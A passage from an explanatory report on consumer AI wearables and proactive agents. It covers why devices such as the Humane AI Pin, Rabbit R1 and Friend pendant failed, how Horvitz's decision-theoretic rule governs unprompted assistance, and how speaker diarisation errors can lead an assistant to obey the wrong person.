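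These returns are better evidence about the product than weak sales would be, because people who return a device have usually tried it. Some may have returned the pin because they felt awkward wearing a camera around other people. But it had no wake word and lit up when its microphone or camera was on, so bystanders had less reason to object to it than to most of today's devices. The reviews offer a simpler explanation for the returns.

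In October 2024, Humane also recalled about 10,500 charging cases for its Ai Pin because the battery could overheat and start a fire, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024).

Humane had reportedly wanted up to $1 billion from a buyer. Nolan (2025) reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* that HP paid less than an eighth of that and retired the pin. HP (2025) said it was getting Humane's software platform, engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications.

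Humane closed the AI Pin's servers on 28 February 2025. Owners lost calls, messages, AI answers and cloud storage, and the pin could do little more than display its battery level. According to The Decoder, only people still within 90 days of purchase could get a refund. A customer who had bought the pin at launch and paid the subscription for ten months had spent about $940 at list prices. Humane deleted the data on its servers, which was good for anyone the pins had photographed, but owners who hadn't saved their pictures and notes by the deadline lost them. 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) called what remained "a $700 brick of e-waste". People with a recalled charging case can no longer get the promised replacement or refund, and the regulator now tells them to throw it away.

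### Rabbit R1

The Rabbit R1 was a bright orange, pocket-sized box, so it was only loosely a wearable. Rabbit announced it in January 2024 and began shipping it that spring for $199, with no subscription. The owner pressed a button and spoke. Rabbit promised that a "large action model" would learn to operate apps as a person does, so the owner could order dinner or a taxi with one sentence.

At launch the R1 worked with only four outside services: Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers found that orders often failed even with these. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, recalls that the device "gave good demo, but little else". According to 404 Media, the R1 was essentially an Android app that passed requests to other companies' services. That might not have mattered if it had worked reliably, but its failures gave buyers reason to ask why they needed a separate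 gadget.

The security lapse came to light in June 2024. Android Authority (2024) reported that a group of developers called Rabbitude had gained access to Rabbit's code on 16 May and found several API keys written directly into it. An API key works like a password that lets one company's software use another's service. These keys gave access to the services that converted speech to text and text to speech, as well as to Google Maps and Yelp. According to Engadget, an outsider could use them to read every response any R1 had ever given, change the answers or disable the devices. Rabbitude also sent journalists emails from Rabbit's internal addresses to prove it had access.

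Rabbitude said Rabbit had known for a month and done nothing. Rabbit said it had heard of an "alleged data breach" only on 25 June. When Rabbit cancelled the key for the R1's voice, the devices temporarily stopped working. Rabbit later blamed an employee for leaking the keys. A Rabbitude researcher told 404 Media that blaming the employee was a distraction, because the keys should never have been in the code. Rabbit's own review supports her point about the keys, since it found more secrets that staff had stored improperly.

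The lapse can't have caused the bad reviews, which came out about two months earlier, but it shows the risk owners would have faced if the R1 had worked as promised. An outsider who can alter a gadget's answers can mislead its owner, and if the gadget also has access to her accounts, an outsider who controls it could spend her money.

About 100,000 people bought an R1, by Rabbit's count, ten times as many as bought an AI Pin. The lower price probably helped, and it also meant that disappointed buyers lost less money. Rabbit outlasted Humane and released a redesigned operating system for the R1 in September 2025.

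### Friend

Of the four devices, only Friend's pendant was built to listen all day and comment unprompted. The startup's website described the pendant as "always listening and forming their own internal thoughts" and said it had "free will" about when to contact its owner, according to Register (2024). It began shipping in the summer of 2025 for $129. A microphone picked up sound throughout the owner's day, and Google's Gemini model wrote comments that were sent to the owner's phone.

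In *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*, Roytburg (2025) describes wearing the pendant for two weeks. While a friend was describing problems at work, the pendant texted Roytburg to ask how she dealt with "all that". It interrupted a meeting with her manager in the same way. When she wanted its help after a break-up over the phone, it had picked up only "fragments" of the call. Answers usually took seven to ten seconds, and she often had to hold the pendant to her lips and repeat herself. It sometimes got things right, such as when it remembered a man who had harassed her in a bar.

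Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, spent $1 million on 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway, Fortune (2025) reported. At that point, he had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped 1,000. People soon covered the posters with graffiti. By December he had sold around 5,000 pendants, he told Duffy in *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*. Even at full price, those sales would have brought in $645,000, less than the subway campaign cost.

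The graffiti is poor evidence of how bystanders react to the device, because almost none of the people who wrote it can have met a Friend wearer. Some wrote about surveillance and data. Others wrote "Get real friends" or "Talk to a neighbor", which object to replacing people with software and would apply equally to a pendant that recorded only its wearer. Schiffmann also says he left white space on the posters to invite defacement. Strangers who noticed Roytburg's pendant stopped her three times to ask about it, but Duffy felt uncomfortable wearing hers around people who hadn't agreed to it.

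The terms were another reason for caution. Roytburg found that they let the company collect audio, video and voice data and train AI on it, although Schiffmann said he didn't plan to train on it. He told Duffy that recordings were encrypted and that owners could stop the pendant from listening by closing the phone app. He chose not to sell it in Europe because he wanted to avoid the regulations there.

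Friend turned to a chatbot on its website in October 2025 after weak pendant sales, according to Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship*. In July 2026 it released a $249 pendant that talks through its own speaker. The new pendant keeps what it has learned about its owner for only 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, notes that owners can't adjust the pendant's personality, and that the company promises never to erase it with an update. That promise is of limited use if the company closes.

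### Comparing the causes

| Device | Usefulness | Acceptance by bystanders | Security | Dependence on the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass | Low for most consumers, higher in some workplaces | Poor: insults and venue bans | One known flaw, fixed before publication | Moderate: some functions outlasted Google's support |
| AI Pin | Low: slow, hot and often wrong | Little sign of organised hostility | No comparable lapse reported | Almost total: useless without Humane's servers |
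| Rabbit R1 | Low at launch: few tasks, often failing | Little sign of organised hostility | Poor: exposed keys opened every response | High: cancelling one key disabled devices |
| Friend | Low in reviewers' tests, though some owners grew attached | Poor, but mostly a reaction to posters | No breach reported, but very broad terms | High: needs the app, and a fee for lasting memory |

All four devices were not useful enough, but only two met widespread hostility. Security problems and dependence on the maker harmed existing owners more than they put off new buyers, at least until Humane's closure gave everyone a reason to ask how long a startup's servers would last.

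Siegler concludes instead that the winning device will be very simple. He thinks the AI Pin was about ten times too complicated, and he admires the $75, single-button Bee that Amazon relaunched in October 2026. Simplicity may well help, but the R1 was also fairly simple to operate and still couldn't reliably order dinner.

### Why Meta's glasses sold

Like Glass, Meta's glasses put a camera and a microphone on the wearer's face. They start at $299, a fifth of what Glass cost, before adjusting for inflation. They look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and EssilorLuxottica sells them in its shops. Reuters credits the combination of the company's fashionable designs and Meta's AI with making smart glasses mainstream.

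Looks and price can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta had already sold Ray-Ban glasses at the same starting price of $299. Its first model, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in September 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that by February 2023 Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs, and fewer than a tenth of them were in regular monthly use. Sales over that period averaged under 20,000 pairs a month, compared with more than 580,000 a month in 2025, including the Oakley models.

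Changed norms don't explain that jump very well either. Since 2013, people had grown more used to cameras in public and to strangers talking aloud with earbuds in, but most of this change had already happened by 2021, when Ray-Ban Stories sold poorly.

The second generation of Meta's glasses, released in October 2023, had a better camera and better sound, could stream live video and soon had an AI assistant that could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. Meta also sold more styles by 2025. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but most made the glasses more useful. When the AI got an answer wrong, the glasses still worked as sunglasses, headphones and a camera, while the AI Pin had no such fallback. Meta's glasses also work alongside a phone, whereas Humane asked people to pay for a second mobile line.

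### Whether sales show that bystanders accept the glasses

Sales figures reflect only the decisions of the people who will wear the glasses. Even if each of the roughly 9 million pairs sold by the end of 2025 had gone to a different American, more than 97 per cent of the population would have had no part in those decisions. Sales figures also don't show how often owners wear the glasses around other people. Most buyers of Ray-Ban Stories had stopped using them, and *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, July 2026) reported that online hostility was affecting owners of the current models.

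Surveys suggest that people can want smart glasses for themselves and still object to other people's. In the Bitkom survey, 43 per cent of Germans had used smart glasses or wanted to, and 76 per cent objected to other people's glasses recording them. Those figures add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of respondents must have been in both groups. The survey can't show whether attitudes have softened since Glass, because nobody asked the same questions in 2013.

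According to Reuters, the backlash against AI devices has been strongest against Meta's glasses, which are also the best-selling. British pubs have restricted them, much as the Seattle bar banned Glass. Hostility from bystanders may have helped cause Glass to fail, since it was a $1,500 headset that few people needed, but people have kept buying Meta's glasses, which are cheaper and which their owners like.

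The lack of arguments in cafés is also weak evidence that people accept Meta's glasses, because bystanders can't object to a device they don't recognise. The display above a Glass wearer's eye was hard to miss, but a stranger may take Meta's glasses for ordinary Ray-Bans, a resemblance that also helped them sell. A better test of acceptance would be to repeat the Seattle café interviews with current glasses, after telling customers what the glasses can do.

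Google returned to camera glasses in November 2026, with models from $395 that run its Gemini AI on Samsung's hardware. Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026) lists a tamper-resistant recording light, automatic redaction of faces and limits on real-time face recognition. All three features address what people disliked about the camera on Glass, so Google isn't assuming that those objections have gone away.

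## How an assistant decides to act unprompted

When Friend's pendant texted Roytburg while her friend was describing problems at work, its software had decided that a comment was worth the interruption. Unlike an assistant that only answers commands, one that acts unprompted has to make this decision all day, often with no feedback on whether the wearer agreed.

### From a remark to a calendar entry

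Suppose a friend says "Let's meet Thursday" to someone wearing an AI pendant. To add the meeting to the wearer's calendar, the assistant has to notice the cue, infer a goal, choose a response and carry it out.

When a friend says to the wearer, "We should meet on Thursday", the cue is the proposal to meet. After speech recognition transcribes the words, the software has to distinguish the proposal from other sentences that mention a day, such as "I was ill on Thursday". The wearer's goal is harder to infer. She might want a calendar entry, a reminder on Wednesday night or a table for two, or she might want nothing because she hopes the plan will lapse. The friend gave no time or place and may not have meant this week.

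The assistant can then stay silent, make a suggestion, ask a question or act. A suggestion can stay on a screen until the wearer looks at it, while a question needs an answer. The assistant acts through accounts the wearer has connected. It could add a private entry to her calendar, send the friend an invite, or move the dental appointment she already has on Thursday afternoon.

*Vinci2* (2026), a paper on assistants that watch continuous video from the wearer's point of view, criticises earlier methods for generally treating the detection of an event and the decision to intervene as one step. Even an assistant that correctly detects a friend proposing a meeting may not need to intervene, because the wearer may have typed it into her phone while the friend was still talking.

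*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, treated the decision to act unprompted as a separate problem. It described LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email and calendar software Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule something. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to correct and save. If it couldn't work out the day, it opened the calendar to the most likely week.

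LookOut's task was easier than a pendant's. Its input was already text, and the message the user had just opened showed what she was looking at.

### Horvitz's rule

The rule behind LookOut comes from decision theory and works just as well for the pendant. Let *p* be the probability that the wearer wants the action, given what the assistant has picked up. Horvitz assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user, to each of four cases: the assistant acts or does nothing, and she wants the action or doesn't. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

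- Acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- Doing nothing: *p* × *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, unwanted)

If she wants the action, acting beats doing nothing by some amount *B*, the benefit. If she doesn't, acting is worse by some amount *C*, the cost. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and the assistant should act when that is above zero:

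*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Horvitz draws the two expected utilities as straight lines on a graph. They cross at this threshold.

Suppose a reminder on the wearer's screen has a benefit of 4 if she wants it and a harm of 1 if she doesn't, since she only has to swipe it away. The threshold for *p*, the probability that she wants it, is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. A message telling the friend that Thursday is fine might also have a benefit of 4, but an unwanted one could have a harm of 20, because the wearer would have to either apologise or turn up. Its threshold is 20/(20 + 4), or about 83 per cent. If the assistant estimates *p* at 60 per cent for both, it should show the reminder and leave the message unsent.

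The threshold also depends on what the wearer is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is absorbed in another task, and that failing to help is worse when she is in a hurry. If the same reminder buzzes while the wearer is giving a talk and does 6 units of harm instead of 1, its threshold rises to 60 per cent.

An assistant can also ask first. Suppose asking "Shall I tell her Thursday works?" is worth 3 if the wearer wants the message sent, slightly less than simply sending it, and −1 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than silence when *p* is above 25 per cent. Sending without asking is better than asking only when *p* is above 95 per cent, up from the threshold of 83 per cent when asking wasn't an option. With these numbers, the assistant should never ask whether to give the reminder, because the question would be as much bother as the reminder itself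 and less useful.

### Adding harm to bystanders

Horvitz's utilities count only effects on the user. That hardly mattered for LookOut, which opened a calendar on the user's screen, but a message sent in the wearer's name also affects her friend, who might turn down another invitation for Thursday. If the harm to the friend from a mistaken message is 10, *C* rises from 20 to 30 and the threshold for sending rises from 83 to 88 per cent. The threshold for the reminder stays at 20 per cent because the friend never sees the reminder.

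Some actions harm a bystander even when the wearer wants them. Imagine a kitchen speaker that reads out a reminder about her partner's clinic appointment in front of guests. The harm to the partner, *H*, now counts against the action whether or not she wanted the reminder. It reduces the benefit to *B* − *H* and raises the cost to *C* + *H*, so while *H* is smaller than *B* the assistant should act only when

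*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*C* + *B*)

With the reminder's original numbers, a harm of 2 raises the threshold from 20 to 60 per cent. A harm of 4, as large as the benefit, raises it to 100 per cent. Reading the reminder aloud would then be unjustified even if the assistant knew for certain that the wearer wanted it.

These sums count a point of harm to the partner the same as a point of benefit to the wearer, which is an ethical choice rather than a technical one. Someone also has to choose the values. LookOut came with default utilities and let users change them or set the thresholds directly. Bystanders can't change these settings, and a wearer who never learns how much a mistake harmed her friend will probably give that harm too little weight.

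### Why most interventions can be unwanted

Even an accurate assistant can be wrong most of the times it intervenes, because most of what it hears calls for no help. Suppose it checks 500 times a day whether to help, about once every two minutes while the wearer is awake, and help is needed only five of those times. If it detects 90 per cent of those five and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other 495, it will intervene about 14 times a day, and about 10 of those interventions will be false alarms.

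| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant intervenes | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Assistant stays silent | 0.5 | 485.1 |
| Total moments | 5 | 495 |

The assistant intervenes 14.4 times on an average day, and only 31 per cent of those interventions are wanted. Most wake-word activations are also unwanted in a house where people rarely give commands.

A rate of 31 per cent is good enough for reminders but not for sent messages. It is above the reminder's threshold of 20 per cent. If every intervention is a reminder, the wearer gains 4.5 × 4 points and loses 9.9 × 1, a net gain of 8.1 points a day. If every intervention is a sent message, she gains the same 18 points but loses 198. Reminders are therefore a sensible place for a maker to start, though even a wearer who comes out ahead may tire of dismissing two out of three.

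Detecting more needs barely helps. If the assistant caught all five but still raised 9.9 false alarms a day, only 34 per cent of its interventions would be wanted. To reach the 83 per cent needed for messages, it would have to cut false alarms to 0.9 a day, which means lowering the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. As with wake words, a stricter threshold would also make it miss more needs.

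The same calculation affects how to read test scores. If half of the 500 moments called for help, an assistant with the same error rates would intervene correctly 225 times and wrongly five times, so 98 per cent of its interventions would be wanted. A test set full of moments that call for help can therefore make an assistant look far better than it would in everyday use.

### Tests of proactive assistants

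Researchers call an assistant proactive if it offers help without being asked. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this in language models, used records of people's activity while coding, writing or going about daily life. At each event, a model could propose a task or stay silent. A second model, trained on human judgements, predicted whether the user would have accepted the proposal.

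The best model in the study scored 66 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of needs a model detects with the share of its offers that users accept. It detected every need, but about half of its offers were unwanted. A program that offered help at every event would also have detected every need, so the model had mainly learned what to offer and much less about when not to offer help.

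*ContextAgent* (2025), by Yang, Xu and colleagues, moved closer to wearables by using what smart glasses and earphones pick up. Its test has 1,000 samples from nine everyday situations and gives the assistant 20 tools, so it also covers the final step of carrying out an action. The system was up to 8.5 per cent more accurate than the alternatives at predicting whether to help, and up to 6 per cent more accurate at using the tools. The gains are modest and don't measure how many false alarms a wearer would get in a day.

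Most work in 2026 uses first-person video. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) has 2,400 videos and covers two kinds of help. The assistant must either alert the wearer to an object or action, or work out what a particular person intends in one of ten settings, including cooking, shopping, driving and work. The second kind is closer to the Thursday example, because the right response depends on the person. A wearer who memorizes all her appointments might not want the entry that another would welcome.

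*ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests whether an assistant can decide when to start remembering something, when to update the memory and when to stop, without being asked. Researchers then score the assistant on whether it can answer later questions. In the Thursday example, the assistant would store the plan on Monday, update it if the friend switched to Friday, and drop it once they had met. The paper describes most earlier proactive assistants as waiting for a turn in a conversation before offering anything, which is no use to someone who isn't talking to the assistant.

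Saving a wrong memory harms the wearer less than sending a wrong message, so under Horvitz's rule an assistant can store things on fairly weak evidence. But storing a memory already creates a record that the friend didn't agree to. An assistant that stores a lot but seldom acts may therefore suit the wearer while making the consent problem worse.

*EgoPro-Bench* draws its videos from existing public collections, so nobody in them can react to the assistant or switch it off. A test like this can measure whether a model recognises a need that somebody has labelled. Researchers would have to give people the device to find out whether wearers would still want its help after two weeks of false alarms.

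### When people welcome an interruption

An assistant can choose the right action but take it at the wrong time. Horvitz recorded how long several LookOut users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. The delay increased with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until users had probably finished reading. If a user ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when LookOut estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

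The sound of a conversation can help an assistant judge whether to interrupt. Hudson, Fogarty, Atkeson and colleagues (2003) recorded four office workers and repeatedly asked them how open they were to interruption. People then noted from the recordings what simple sensors could have detected, such as whether anyone was talking. Statistical models based on these notes predicted the workers' answers with about 78 per cent accuracy. Talking was one of the best signs that someone didn't want to be interrupted.

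An assistant that takes its cues from conversation picks them up when the wearer least wants to hear from it. For example, it might hear "Let's meet Thursday" while she is talking with a friend. It could wait until she is alone, but by then the friend, who could have quickly confirmed the day, has left.

*Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (Cha, Kim, Park and colleagues, 2020) tested a smart speaker that started conversations with students in their rooms. For a week, it asked 40 residents whether they were free to talk, and they gave about 3,500 answers. Their willingness depended on how busy they were, their mood, whether talking would clash with what they were doing, and whether other people were there. A microphone can pick up some of this, but it can hardly detect a bad mood in someone sitting silently. The participants were also students sharing rooms, who aren't typical of households.

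*Sensible Agent* (Lee et al., 2025) describes an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that adapts how it offers help to the situation and accepts silent answers, such as a nod when the wearer's hands are full. Ten people tried it and found it less mentally demanding than an assistant they had to ask aloud. But a nod doesn't alert a companion to the assistant, as a spoken answer would.

These studies involved few people, and none tested a device that listens all day and has access to the wearer's accounts. Journalists' reports on commercial products go further but are anecdotal. Sabrina Ortiz, a technology journalist who had been sceptical of software agents, began receiving unprompted observations from OpenAI's Dots soon after setting it up. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that they "honestly amazed" her. Roytburg, by contrast, found the Friend pendant's comments a nuisance. One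 likely reason is that Dots works from connected apps, while the pendant had only fragments of speech and could do little except comment.

### What Muse and Dots may do unasked

Muse and Dots are software agents that run on company servers and use a person's apps. Both launched in September 2026, and neither needs a microphone in the room.

Meta (2026) says that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details a person "only mentioned once". Its examples include turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list and remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Muse can also open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on someone's behalf. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, users can adjust how proactive it is.

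Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission where needed. Since November, Muse has also been able to phone businesses for paying subscribers, to make appointments and reservations or wait on hold, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026).

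OpenAI sets similar limits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives her "dot" a goal, connects apps and defines what it can do on its own. When she isn't using it, the dot looks through those apps with read-only tools for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it, and that they must always change passwords themselves.

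In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, it prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes a real case from OpenAI's announcement, in which a tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after he approved. Since late October, dots have also been able to text unrequested updates to some American users.

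In Horvitz's terms, both companies treat a mistaken email or purchase as so harmful that the agent should ask first, however confident it is. This safeguard works even when the agent's confidence is misplaced. But a fixed list is crude. Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions, so it is unclear whether Muse would ask before moving a dental appointment through a form on the clinic's website.

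Read-only access limits the harm a mistake can do, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that users of that earlier proactive feature might get tips for a project they had already finished. When a dot reads an inbox for ways to help, it also reads what other people wrote there. A friend who emails "Let's meet Thursday" gives the agent the same cue as one who says it aloud, though the one who emails at least knows that her words will stay in the inbox.

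### Where listening and acting already meet

Amazon's Bee, which drafts emails and creates calendar invites, is the clearest example on sale of a device that acts on what it hears. It could respond to the friend's remark over coffee, which Muse and Dots would never have heard. Under Horvitz's rule, Bee could prepare an invite at the low threshold for a reminder, but would need to meet the higher threshold for a message before sending it.

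OpenAI sells no hardware, but its Mac app has a Meetings plugin, in beta since September, that takes notes on what people say and produces summaries with action items. It deletes the audio once the notes are ready. A colleague's "Let's meet Thursday" can become an action item, but ChatGPT drafts a follow-up or updates a project plan only when the user asks.

Both companies plan to narrow that gap. In September, Meta said that Muse was "coming soon" to its AI glasses, which would give the agent a camera and microphones. Ortiz reported on 2 December that OpenAI is working on letting dots join meetings, take notes and start follow-ups. If press descriptions are right, OpenAI's planned speaker would do something similar at home. Each of these would let an agent that already has access to email and calendars also hear remarks from people who never set it up.

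## How an assistant mistakes who spoke and whose wishes count

The microphone in a pendant or kitchen speaker picks up the user, her guests and the television as one mixed signal, with no label showing who is speaking. By contrast, an agent that reads an inbox can usually tell the user's words from a friend's, because an email normally carries its sender's address. Even when the voice is the user's, she may be repeating someone else's words, as when she says, "So my boss told me to cancel the whole trip." An assistant with access to her travel bookings has to recognise that she is telling a story rather than giving an instruction.

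### Separating the voices

Speaker attribution usually starts with diarisation, which divides a recording by speaker without knowing who any of the speakers are. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design. The software finds the stretches that contain speech, cuts them into segments, turns the voice in each segment into a list of numbers, and groups segments with similar numbers, so that each group should contain one person's speech.

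*Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) distinguishes two errors in counting speakers, merging two people under one label and splitting one person between two labels. Merging is more dangerous for an assistant that takes commands, because the assistant may give a guest's words the wearer's authority. Splitting may only cause it to ignore some of what the wearer says.

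The usual measure is the diarisation error rate:

(missed speech + false detections + speech credited to the wrong person) / total speaking time

Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of recordings in five languages. The best, a commercial service, had an error rate of 11.2 per cent, and missed speech was the most common mistake. That service's error rate was lower with five or more speakers (6.6 per cent) than with two (9.9 per cent). A likely reason is that most of the large groups were on television or at press events, where people largely took turns, while most of the pairs were on the telephone and talked over each other more.

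Software that tracks who is speaking makes more errors in noisy rooms. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found error rates of 17 to 22 per cent for meetings in Brockton, where the recordings were noisier and had more overlapping speech, and at most 6.8 per cent in the other cities. Part of the error reflects disagreement over when somebody starts or stops talking, since the human annotators themselves differed by 15.2 per cent. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a still higher rate of 44.71 per cent for body-worn cameras, although only 7.71 points of that came from crediting speech to the wrong person. The rest was speech the software missed or detected where there was none.

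*The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to transcribe Mandarin conversations recorded on smart glasses and label the speakers. The winning system had an error rate of 5.23 per cent for two people talking and 27.95 per cent for meetings of three to eight people. Every other entry was above 48 per cent for the meetings. These scores overstate how often the software named the wrong person, because they also include mistakes in the words, and a misattributed character can count twice, as missing from one person's speech and extra in another's.

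In another part of the contest, the best system correctly answered 93 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the meetings. Following what people decided seems easier than tracking who said what, so an assistant might record a promise correctly but remind the wrong person.

Attribution errors matter less when software can collect evidence over time. In the council study, a later step still identified speakers' roles correctly 90.8 per cent of the time in Brockton, because it took a majority vote over several clips of each person. A device that builds a profile over weeks can do something similar, but a command may be a single three-word remark, which provides much less evidence.

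### Matching a voice to the wearer

Diarisation groups speech by speaker but doesn't identify the speakers. The assistant compares each group with the wearer's enrolled voice to find out which one is hers. Engineers set how close the match must be, which involves the same kind of trade-off as for a wake word.

*Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) measured both steps on artificially assembled conversations and found a diarisation error rate of 8.70 per cent. The first two columns below show the matching results. The other two apply those results to an imagined day on which the device picks up 100 remarks from the wearer and 200 from strangers.

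| Strangers accepted by mistake | Enrolled speakers recognised | Wearer's remarks missed | Strangers' remarks credited to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88.8% | 11 | 1 |
| 1% | 93.0% | 7 | 2 |
| 5% | 96.8% | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 97.6% | 2 | 20 |

In Horvitz's rule, doubt about who spoke lowers *p*, the probability that the wearer wants an action. Suppose she wants a message sent 90 per cent of the time when she proposed it, and never when a stranger did. At the strictest setting, about 99 per cent of the remarks credited to her are hers, so *p* is about 89 per cent, above the 83 per cent threshold for sending a message in the earlier example. At the loosest setting, only 83 per cent are hers, so *p* falls to 75 per cent, below the threshold, and the assistant shouldn't send the message.

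A correct match still doesn't show whom she was talking to. *Talking to Me or Someone Else?* (2026) examines the similar problem of detecting, in first-person video, when other people are addressing the wearer. People speak and move their lips whether they are addressing her, somebody else or themselves, and they may switch listeners within seconds. A live system also has to identify the listener before the conversation continues. It may be unclear who is being asked "Can you book it?" until the man across the table answers, "Sure."

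Knowing who is speaking doesn't establish what that person has the authority to do. A couple might both enrol with their kitchen speaker, but that doesn't give either of them the authority to cancel the other's dental appointment.

### The message from Portland

In May 2018 a woman near Portland, Oregon, who gave her name as Danielle, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. He told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately, Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, reported. An Amazon Echo speaker had sent him a recording of the couple discussing hardwood floors, according to ABC13's *Amazon* (2018). WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* quotes Amazon's explanation, which has four steps:

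1. The Echo picked up a word that sounded like "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It interpreted more of the conversation as a name in the couple's contact list, and asked aloud whether the name was right.
4. It interpreted yet more conversation as "right", and sent the recording.

Engadget's *Amazon Echo recorded a conversation and sent it to a random contact* (2018) described the recording as sent without warning. That fits Amazon's account if the couple didn't notice either question the device asked. According to the family, Amazon's engineers found the event in the device's logs.

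The confirmation in the last step should have caught the first three mistakes. It failed because the Echo used the same microphone and speech recogniser to listen for the answer, and took it from the same conversation it had already misheard as a wake word, a command and a name. People also often say "right" in conversation. Recognising the couple's voices might not have helped, because they were entitled to send messages but weren't talking to the Echo.

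Amazon called this string of events unlikely, and for any one household it was. But if one misactivation in a million ended this way, ten million speakers that each misfired 0.6 times a day, as in the earlier illustration, would send about six such messages every day. If background talk passed for a "yes" one time in ten, a spoken confirmation would stop only nine out of ten mistaken messages. Requiring a tap on a phone would stop almost all of them, because background talk couldn't trigger it.

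An assistant's own voice can make it harder for the device to tell who is speaking. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a simulation in which software attributing a conversation partner's words got 66.3 per cent of them wrong while the glasses were playing sound. Cancelling the echo cut this to 13.8 per cent. Errors are therefore more likely when someone answers before the assistant has finished its question.

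### Obeying the right person without identifying everyone

Siri Recap doesn't identify speakers or even separate them into "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". This doesn't give strangers control of the assistant, because Recap takes no commands from the conversations it summarises. But it does lead to notes like Victoria Song's, which presented TikTok videos as part of her life. Tangermann quotes her view that such summaries are "funny but ultimately unhelpful".

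These summaries would be less funny if an assistant used them as its memory. It might mistake a video about a divorce for news about the wearer and start suggesting lawyers. It could also confuse one person with another. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that Cox's partner found the summary of the therapy session inaccurate. If that summary didn't name the speaker, an assistant reading it later could also assume that the patient was Cox.

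Identifying voices helps an assistant obey the right person, but it means collecting biometric data from everyone else within range. If only the wearer is enrolled, the device has less to store, but it still has to measure guests' voices, which raises legal doubts in Illinois.

A wearable may be able to avoid some of this. *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (2025) notes that the wearer's voice is typically the loudest in recordings from a body-worn device. A pendant could use loudness to label speech as "wearer" or "someone else" without keeping anyone's voiceprint. Glasses can also compare the sound at several microphones. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025) describes a setup with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a dummy head that played the wearer's speech, surrounded by loudspeakers that played the bystanders'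 speech.

This would stop a pendant from treating a television as its owner, unless the owner held the phone or remote speaker close to the pendant. It wouldn't work for a kitchen speaker, because a guest may well be standing nearer than the owner. It also wouldn't identify which guest said what, so the assistant's notes would stay vague.

### What a guest says in confidence

Even an assistant that always knows who spoke must still decide whose wishes to follow. Suppose a guest tells the wearer over dinner that she is pregnant and hasn't told her employer. The guest probably won't mind if the assistant leaves wine off the wearer's next grocery order. But if it adds her due date to a calendar that the wearer shares with colleagues, her employer may find out.

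Storing the news can cause problems even if the note is private and the wearer will remember the news anyway. Months later, the assistant may draw on the note while drafting an email to a mutual friend. In the terms of contextual integrity, the guest attached a condition to what she said, and an assistant that stores the news without that condition will sooner or later violate it.

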